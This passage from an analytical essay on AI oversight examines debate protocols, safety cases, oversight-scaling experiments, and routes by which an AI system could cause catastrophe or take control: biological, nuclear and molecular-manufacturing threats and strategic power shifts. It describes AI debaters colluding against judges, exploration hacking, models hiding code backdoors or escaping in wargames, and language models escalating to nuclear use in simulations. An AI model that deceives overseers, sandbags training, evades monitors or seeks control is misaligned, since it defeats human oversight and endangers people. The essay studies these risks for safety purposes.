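This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had come up in experiments. It could easily arise with the air programme. The system could split the claim that the devices are safe into thousands of claims about materials, doses and interactions, and perhaps neither debater could find the false one.

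An earlier version of debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the complete argument, in enough detail for a human to judge any part of it. In the programming example, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which would take most of the effort that debate was supposed to save.

### Prover and estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep the savings by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and chooses a smaller claim to continue with. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to settle directly. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward that grows with the size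 of the error.

In the simplest obfuscated argument, Alice makes ten claims, one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being it, which is enough to reject Alice's conclusion. To score well, Alice would have to find a claim for which 10% is badly wrong, and the only such claim is the false one. If she chooses a claim at random, it will probably be true, and Bob's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point.

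The main theorem requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. (This ρ is unrelated to Christiano's limit on how much one decision can matter.) For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

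The theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of levels in the debate.

- **An honest Alice can win.** If she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is stable, then on almost every question her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **A dishonest Alice can't do as well.** For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin of error. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but the theorem limits how much more.

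To earn the full reward, Alice therefore has to be right almost all the time. Developers could check whether training had worked by looking at her average reward afterward.

If an argument isn't stable, Bob can defeat it even when it's correct. That makes debate less useful but not less safe, and rejecting a good decisive plan is better than approving a bad one.

Arguments about decisive plans often depend on everything going right. Suppose a plan is safe only if all of its 1,024 components are safe, and Alice keeps dividing the list in half. Then ρ is 2 and the debate is ten levels deep, so an honest Alice is sure of only 1/2^11, or about 1/2,000. Bob's margin of error, η, has to be smaller than that. The computation he needs in the proof grows with 1/η², so he needs more than four million times as much as with a margin of 1. The human would have less work, since they would still have to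 judge only one component. But the computation would be feasible only if the plan had enough redundancy to survive the failure of many components.

The computation he needs also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes at each level. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

According to the July 2026 version of the paper, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of its authors found and fixed the error. This illustrates how hard it is to check even a short mathematical argument written by honest experts.

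The biggest limitation for a decisive plan is that the second half of the theorem is about averages over many questions. It allows Bob to lose some debates, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The theorem also assumes that the human is right about the small claims at the end and that training produces debaters who play this well.

Yudkowsky also objects that sufficiently intelligent systems might cooperate with each other against the judge. Training discourages this by rewarding each debater for beating the other, but two systems that shared the goal of seeing a plan go ahead might still give up a reward to get it approved.

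### A safety case that needs low stakes

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate in practice. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is about an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

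One copy of the system answers researchers' questions and can't run any code. Another copy runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps twelve hours, which would replace one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. Then the developers reset the data centre.

The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
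2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the system is in use.
4. Errors in that share of cases can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third and fourth claims limit the argument to cases where the stakes are low. Retraining can correct a system that starts to go wrong only if people can still retrain it after its first mistakes.

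The fourth claim depends on how many errors it takes to cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as though the system had chosen it to do as much damage as possible. If the system makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1%, the developer has to show that 100 malicious decisions inside the closed data centre couldn't together lead to an unacceptable outcome. That may be possible if the data centre is secure and the developer keeps resetting it. With a decisive plan, one wrong approval is enough to cause a disaster, so an error rate of 1% means a 1% chance of disaster.

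The developer could hold several debates about the same plan. The sketch does this for the finished research paper, which people use only if it passes every time. If each debate wrongly approves a bad paper 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a bad paper has a one in 100,000 chance of passing five debates. But if all five debates miss the same kind of flaw, a paper with that flaw will pass every time.

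Random mistakes by human judges should average out during training, so Buhl and colleagues worry more about systematic ones. A dishonest debater might, for example, use the same word in two senses. In the air programme, a device might count as "off" in one claim because its fan has stopped and in another because it can't receive commands. Each claim would be true, but together they would seem to support the false conclusion that no one can control a device once it's off. A judge who sees only one small claim can't notice that the meaning has changed.

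Another problem is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain winning strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might never use an argument that it doesn't want people to know about. The developers would see its performance stop improving and wrongly conclude that it was playing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

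They don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument from their sketch, though they hope better techniques will change that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this whole line of work for departing from how other industries use safety cases. Engineers in those industries look for hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers tend to write a justification after the system is built. This matters for decisive plans because once a finished plan reaches the overseer, it's too late to design it so that people can check it.

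### How oversight does as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones by setting language models against each other in four games. In each game, a player called the Guard tries to keep oversight working and a player called Houdini tries to defeat it.

They rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict who will win. A player who is 400 points behind should win about 9% of the time. Each model got one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. For general ability, the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gave the better answer. They fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability, and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead in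 general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right after three rounds, without seeing the source text | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that someone has hidden a malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

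Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. The estimates fall further as the gap grows. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that US regulators want the yearly chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000.

These estimates already assume that people use several steps of oversight where that helps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee a still stronger one. Suppose overseeing is easier than evading, so that a Guard 400 points behind in general ability still wins half the time. If an intermediate model splits the gap into two steps of 200 points, the Guard in each step wins about 76% of the time. Both have to win, which happens about 58% of the time, only slightly better than half. If overseeing and evading were equally hard, the extra step would lower the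 chance of success.

The trends within the games are more encouraging than the table. In Debate, stronger judges were right more often, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling the judge. In Backdoor Code, as general ability rose, models improved faster at evading oversight than at detecting evasion. Stronger models were more likely to write malfunctions that worked, but they were no better at hiding them.

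There are good reasons not to take the exact numbers too seriously. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and those models may not behave like a system with its own reasons to deceive. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much better at both deceiving and detecting deception. A story about escaping is also very different from a real escape. But none of these results comes close to the reliability that a decisive plan would require.

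Other experiments have tested debate with both human and AI judges. Buhl and colleagues report that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judges lack, such as a text they haven't read. So far it hasn't had the same benefit when judges and debaters have the same information and the debaters are only better at reasoning. An overseer judging a decisive plan would probably have less information than the debaters and also be worse at reasoning. Debaters could supply the missing information by quoting it, but that wouldn't give the overseer their ability to reason.

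### Which decisive plans people could judge

An overseer is most likely to judge a plan correctly when the plan's safety depends on something people can state precisely. For example, an AI system might rewrite the software that runs hospitals and power grids, and provide machine-checked proofs that certain kinds of attack can't succeed. People wouldn't need to understand the code, but they would need to read the theorem statements and decide whether they cover the attacks that matter.

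People could probably also judge a plan to do familiar work on an unfamiliar scale, such as fixing the security flaws in the world's most important software. Each part is work that some engineer can understand, but the plan is hard to check because there is so much of it and because the parts have to fit together. Debate would help with the amount of checking, as long as a few missed errors wouldn't ruin the plan.

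A plan that people can carry out in stages, like Critch's pivotal processes, is easier to judge than its final effects suggest. The overseer can focus mainly on the stage after which nobody can stop or reverse the plan. If that stage is still too hard to judge, people can leave it out and keep a way to stop the plan.

Yudkowsky is right that no known method would let an overseer correctly approve a plan that works all at once and depends on something people don't understand. The overseer could still reject such a plan, often for simple reasons. For example, people don't need to know how self-replicating machines work to reject a plan that releases billions of them with no way to call them back.

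Shlegeris's conclusion about pivotal actions still holds if the overseer rejects everything it can't check. But people could save the world with a few checked actions, as he describes, only if a plan they can judge is also strong enough to end the danger, and nobody has shown that such a plan exists.

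## What destruction by biological, nuclear or nanotechnological means would require

Habryka named biological weapons, nuclear weapons and nanotechnology as ways for a much smarter AI system to kill nearly everyone, but didn't describe what using them would involve. All three need work in the physical world, which takes time, materials and usually people, so someone other than the system's overseer may have a chance to notice.

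It helps to ask the same four questions about each technology:

1. Is the capability real or conjectured?
2. How many physical steps would it take, and how many people would have to help?
3. At which steps could an overseer or an institution intervene?
4. Would it give its user power, or only destroy?

### Killing everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation examined whether an AI system that tried to kill every human being could succeed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis with three scenarios.

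In the first scenario, the system somehow launches all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads that nine countries own. RAND expects some people to survive even this, because there aren't enough warheads to hit everyone or to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The researchers found a pandemic harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They thought engineered diseases could probably kill an even larger share, but the attacker would still have to reach isolated communities. The report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes at length, neither calls a pandemic a likely extinction risk nor rules it out.

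The third scenario is deliberately overheating the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. According to the report, this is a true extinction threat and so could refute the hypothesis, but it is unclear what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to secretly manufacture the gases on an enormous scale.

In every scenario, the system would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems that do the damage, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it were dead. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people currently supply. A system that killed most of those people would probably stop working before it could find the survivors.

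Critics of the study object that even if three researchers can't find a workable plan, a much more intelligent system might. They also see no reason why such a system would limit itself to these three methods. That's fair, but nobody can assess a method that nobody has thought of, so the objection only leaves the question open.

A better objection is that the system could take control first, after which it would face no deadline. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands surrendered the next day. The bombing had killed about one in every 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI system in control could have people build whatever it would need later, including machines to replace them, so it wouldn't have to be able to survive without people at the start.

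The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and was threatening to bomb more cities. To force a surrender, an AI system would need something comparable. But the objection shows that gaining control is most of the difficulty. RAND's calculations mainly apply to a system that tries to kill everyone without gaining control first.

The system may not need to aim at extinction to cause it. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by taking their land. RAND concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, but a system with permanent control could drive humans extinct in a similar way if it used the land and energy for something else.

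Much of what people fear from AI falls short of extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose any real influence over the future. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people, but allows eventual recovery.

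RAND's standard is extinction, which is much higher than catastrophe. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not meet it, but would still be a catastrophe. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* agrees that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. Even if the chance of extinction is tiny, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people could be much more likely, and it wouldn't require a system that can run without human maintenance.

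### Biological weapons

Biological weapons and pandemics are real, but a disease that could end civilisation remains conjectured, since nobody is known to have made one. The 1918 influenza, a natural pandemic, killed 50 to 100 million people. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a much smaller effort, with money, trained scientists and several years to work, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody.

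AI might let fewer and less skilled people do this work. Researchers call such help "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have an AI model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment in a real laboratory. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together stand in for the practical side of making a virus.

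Everyone could use the internet. Half of them could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The only instruction anyone received was safety training and a short course on using language models.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models therefore made no detectable difference to the main result.

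The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. When they pooled the five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

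The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they also worked alone for only four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home, which made it harder. We can also infer little from the results about how much AI would help a trained biologist or a government.

One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, which people get from doing the work and find hard to put into words. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single language model. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, improving written advice won't remove it. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis of the participants' conversations by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that the models also frequently gave wrong answers and that 2026 models give more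 accurate ones. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do today.

AI already helps much more with work that needs only a computer than with hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier trial that reported an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models match or outperform experts at tasks that combine biology and software. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to join pieces of DNA. As robots take over more of the handling, a project needs fewer people with laboratory skills.

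AI developers use evidence like this to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which they have promised extra safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to give a novice substantial help with a known type of weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached such a threshold.

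A small study can't easily rule this out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, by testing how much each helped novices plan the making of a biological weapon. Nobody did laboratory work. The sample was small, one result was a large outlier, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

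That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because two models can score about the same whether neither helps or both do. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a reasonable way to judge what one more release adds, but small additions accumulate. If each of ten successive releases helped novices 10% more than the one before, the last would help them about 2.6 times as much as the starting model, although no single comparison would look alarming.

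Someone who follows a model's advice still has to obtain materials. Companies that make DNA to order can use synthesis screening, which means checking each order against the sequences of dangerous organisms and verifying the customer's identity. Screening works even if the customer got their advice from a model that nobody oversees. But in many countries it is voluntary, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert at tasks that included evading it. Companies will have to keep improving their screening as models improve.

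Once an outbreak has begun, surveillance can detect it by looking for unfamiliar diseases in sewage and hospital samples. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller, which gives vaccines and isolation a much better chance of working. Nobody can undo a release, but the air programme would slow any airborne disease, no matter who made it.

If oversight were solved, an attacker couldn't get help from an overseen system by splitting the project into innocent-looking questions, because a correct verdict would depend on the whole project. The attacker would have to use a system without an overseer or do without AI, and the main protection would then be screening and surveillance.

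A disease is a poor way to gain power because it spreads to its user's friends as well as their enemies, and nobody can stop it once the enemy surrenders. This deters most people. It would deter an AI system less, because the system can't fall ill, but it would still lose the people who keep its computers running.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are known to work. An AI system could cause their use either by launching them itself or by influencing people who can.

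To launch nuclear weapons itself, an AI system would need either permission or a way to break in. Nuclear states try to isolate their launch systems from outside networks and generally need several people to carry out a launch order. Building new weapons would be hard to hide, since the nuclear material comes from large industrial plants that inspectors and satellites can watch.

Several governments have said they won't give AI control of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use such weapons. These are political statements without inspections, which would be difficult to arrange because no state wants a rival to examine its launch software.

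The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear launch process because its leaders feared that a first strike would kill them before they could respond. The system could pass on launch orders after their deaths, but by most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

Influencing people could take much less. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear attack, so a system might need to convince only one person, although others would have to carry out the order. RAND's 2025 report distinguishes "soft" disinformation about an enemy's intentions from "hard" disinformation, such as false technical data or signals.

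In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would start with so few. He was right, but an AI system trying to deceive him would have shown him more missiles.

A promise to keep people in control of launches wouldn't prevent a nuclear strike based on false information, because the leader who ordered it would still formally be in control. According to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND researchers thought AI-controlled doomsday machines were unlikely but worried that AI could encourage people to take potentially apocalyptic risks. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes how commanders could order strikes on the advice of AI assistants that have the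 wrong information. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke list six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely, whether states use it within their command systems, around them or against them.

The advice could be dangerous even if nobody meant to deceive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crisis games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action that didn't have to match it. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

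In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 76%, the crisis escalated to threats of a full-scale nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened in three games, but a model chose it in only one. In the other two, a rule simulating accidents replaced GPT-5.2's action with a more extreme one.

Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing, though models sometimes reduced the violence.

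GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. The two sets of games had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference. Even so, someone who had tested the model only in games without a deadline would have badly underestimated how readily it used these weapons in the others.

The results don't show how likely a model would be to start a real war, because the states were fictional, nobody could die, and the game had winners and losers. People might also escalate more in a game than in real life. But Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

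Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic worry is that a leader's staff ask a model for options during a crisis and get none that involve a concession, when a concession would prevent a war.

A perfect overseer would catch this if the staff used it. It would reject a briefing that was false or left out the best option. But it couldn't stop a rival's system from feeding false signals into the country's sensors, or make the president take good advice. Independent sensors, direct lines between governments and more time to decide would help with both problems. (AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence without deceiving anybody, by making hidden weapons easier to find.)

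Nuclear weapons can give their owner a lot of power without being used. A large nuclear war would mostly cause destruction, and would probably destroy the power grids and factories that an AI system depends on. A system that controlled some weapons would therefore gain more by threatening to use them than by using them. But making the threat would reveal the system to people who could still try to shut it down.

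### Molecular manufacturing

Nanotechnology in the broad sense means working with structures between about one and a hundred billionths of a metre across, and every modern computer chip uses it. Molecular manufacturing, the kind that could transform the world, would use tiny programmable machines to guide molecules into place so that chemical bonds form exactly where the designer wants them. RAND didn't give molecular manufacturing a scenario, although Vermeer mentions that the most pessimistic people expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology.

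The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). If such a factory could make the parts for another, production could grow extremely fast. If a one-kilogram factory could copy itself in a day, thirty days of doubling would produce about a million tonnes of factories, given enough energy and raw material.

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2001, Smalley argued that a machine couldn't place atoms one at a time, for two reasons. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that a chemical reaction also involves the atoms around the one that moves, and a machine that controlled all of them would need more "fingers" than there is room for. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that the fingers would be made of atoms too, so the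 atom they were holding might bond to them and not come off in the right place.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a machine moves a reactive molecule to the right spot on the product, where the two react by ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes, the parts of living cells that make proteins, already build complicated molecules by joining smaller ones in a programmed order.

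Smalley and Drexler continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley said that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, where they can't make many of the materials Drexler wanted, such as steel or silicon crystals. He thought that without something like an enzyme, pushing two molecules together would seldom produce the intended reaction. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells and would work more like ordinary factories, with tiny conveyors and computer-controlled arms.

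Smalley's objection about "fingers" addressed a mechanism Drexler had not proposed, but Smalley was right to want experiments. Drexler's calculations showed that parts of his designs could work, but nobody had built them. In 2006, a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient Drexler's kind of manufacturing could become, and it recommended experiments to find out.

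Since then, researchers have made progress on several parts of the problem. They can fold DNA into complicated shapes and place single atoms on a surface using microscopes with very fine tips. In 2013, chemists in Manchester reported a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, but it took many hours to do what a ribosome does in a fraction of a second. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that can build a wide range of products in this way, let alone a copy of itself.

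Molecular manufacturing is still conjectural. No known law of physics rules it out, but that doesn't mean anyone could build it soon or that it would work as well as Drexler hoped.

Nobody knows how to cause destruction with nanotechnology, so nobody can count the physical steps it would take. The first machines would have to come from existing laboratories, so an AI system without robots of its own would need people to make the materials and run the instruments. Yudkowsky thinks it might need very few people, because they could do their part without knowing what they were making. He may be right if the system's first design works, but if the design needs hundreds of corrections, suppliers, laboratory staff and funders would have many more chances to ask what the work is for.

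### Whether better design could replace experiments

Calculation has already replaced a lot of experimental work. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can often predict the shape of a protein in minutes, whereas measuring it in a laboratory might take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein shapes that scientists had measured over several decades. No similar collection of measurements exists for Drexler's machines.

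A much more intelligent system might not need experiments to develop nanotechnology. Physicists have known the basic equations for the behaviour of molecules since the 1920s, so in principle the system could calculate what a new machine would do. In practice, the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations and compare them with experiments to find where they fail. A superhuman system would probably have better approximations, but it would still have to know whether they held for a machine unlike any that existed before.

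Small errors also matter more in a complicated design. Suppose a machine has 500 different parts that all have to work, and the designer is 99% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole machine works the first time is about 0.7%. To have an even chance, the designer would have to be about 99.86% sure of each part. A good designer would add spares and avoid the parts they were least sure of, which could improve the odds a lot. But the easiest way to improve the odds is usually to build some of the parts and test them.

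Current AI systems still need many experiments even for familiar chemistry. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a standard test protein without living cells. The laboratory ran more than 36,000 different reactions in six rounds over six months, and the cost fell from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422. People only prepared, loaded and unloaded materials during the experiments.

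People chose the problem and set the limits of the experiments beforehand, Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty explains in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet and data analysis tools. The team improved some of the biological ingredients at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the model. Shetty doubts that laboratory experiments will ever become unnecessary.

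Choosing which experiment to do next is a separate skill. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next, and asked the agents to decide. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The criteria measure agreement with the laboratory's decision, which wasn't necessarily the best one. One-sentence hints helped, which suggests that the agents often had the knowledge but didn't apply it, so this weakness might disappear quickly.

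None of this shows what a superintelligence could do, but the protein project suggests that a better designer could work much faster by using fewer rounds of experiments, though it would still need some. The laboratory could run thousands of reactions at once, but it had to finish each round before GPT-5 could plan the next. Six rounds took six months. A designer that needed only two might finish in two months, even if it ran just as many reactions in each round.

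Each round gives people another chance to stop the project, because someone has to order materials, book the laboratory and look at the results. If a system could go from a design to a working molecular factory in one attempt, nearly all of these chances would disappear, and stopping the project would depend almost entirely on whether the system had submitted the design to an overseer. It seems unlikely that a system could succeed on the first attempt with a technology nobody has built, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rule it out.

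Unlike the other two technologies, molecular manufacturing could also produce computers, power equipment and robots, so an AI system that controlled a working factory might no longer need people to maintain it. That would meet RAND's hardest requirement. Biological and nuclear weapons are much more readily available, but a system that used them on a large scale would damage the society it still depended on.

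| | Real or conjectured? | Physical steps and human helpers | Where an overseer or institution could intervene | Power or only destruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Real; a disease that could end civilisation is conjectured | Many laboratory steps; skilled people now, perhaps fewer with better AI advice and robots | Requests to overseen AI systems, DNA orders, laboratory access; after release, only detection and response | Mostly destruction; threats might bring some power |
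| Nuclear weapons | Real | Launching: access to protected systems, and usually several people. Influencing: perhaps one deceived leader, plus the people who carry out the order | Isolated launch systems, rules requiring human decisions, independent sensors, checks on AI advice | Power through threats; mostly destruction if used |
| Molecular manufacturing | Conjectured; researchers have demonstrated only some of the pieces | Unknown; probably many rounds of experiments, with people or robots to run them | Review of designs, orders for materials, laboratory work; very few chances if the first design works | Potentially great power, including independence from human maintenance; also destruction |

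## Approved actions that change the balance of power

An overseer judges an AI system's actions on someone's behalf. For example, if a country's leader wants a weapon that no rival can counter, an AI system can design it openly, and the leader's overseer can correctly report that it works and does what the leader asked for. The countries facing the weapon may end up as powerless as if the AI system had taken over by itself, even though nobody deceived the leader or lost control of a machine.

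*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control superintelligence as separate dangers. Solved oversight would protect those people from their own systems, but it wouldn't stop them from using those systems to take over.

Suppose the head of the air company asks for an update that gives her sole control of every device. The overseer works out exactly what the update would do. If a verdict counts as correct when it serves the head of the company, the overseer approves the update.

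One could instead define a correct verdict as one that is good for humanity, so that the overseer would reject the update. But people disagree about what that is. For example, some would approve of disarming a brutal dictatorship without its consent, while others wouldn't trust any country with the power to do it. The head of the company could also replace the overseer with one that would approve the update.

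### Second-strike capability

Nuclear weapons limit what the strongest countries can do to each other. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours interviewed Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace about whether AI could remove this limit.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which is a state's ability to retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike after a nuclear attack. As long as both sides have it, attacking first is suicidal. The number of warheads matters less than whether enough of them would survive. The United States relies on missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks.

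Lalwani described three ways to take this capability away:

- destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which requires knowing where every submarine and truck is
- disable the networks that leaders use to send orders to their nuclear forces
- build missile defences good enough that the rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate

AI might help with all three, by combining data from many sensors, finding weaknesses in command networks or making interceptors cheaper. But an attacker needs near-perfect reliability. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60%. Winter-Levy said one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If one escaped and fired that many, a defence that stopped 99% of them would still let two through.

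*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, but their nuclear deterrent would still work. Such a state might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, or far better drones than anyone else. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also have overturned the nuclear balance, and its rivals' fate would depend on what it wanted. A strategic monopoly is roughly a decisive strategic advantage held by a state.

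The difference between subnuclear dominance and a strategic monopoly matters a lot to the weaker side. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States still has limited leverage over Russia, because Russia can threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war over the issues it cares about most. A country facing subnuclear dominance could lose many disputes and still make that threat, which it couldn't do under a strategic monopoly.

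Some actions that lead to a strategic monopoly look harmless, such as building missile defences, since an interceptor can only destroy a missile that someone has fired. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that truly effective missile defence would let a nuclear-armed state strike first without fear of retaliation, even if the strike missed many of the enemy's weapons. A leading power that expected its rivals to build such defences might feel pressure to attack before it lost its advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union worried about this enough to restrict missile defences by treaty in 1972.

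### Whether deterrence would survive

Winter-Levy expects submarines to remain very hard to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and noise from waves and a growing number of ships makes it harder to detect. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

An AI system could help find missile submarines by directing underwater drones and combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones. Most can't stay out for long, and some would have to operate where the other side could sabotage them. Rivals would also respond, perhaps by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy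 cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States never attempted a disarming strike, which would also have had to destroy the Soviet Union's other nuclear weapons at the same moment, including the missiles in silos.

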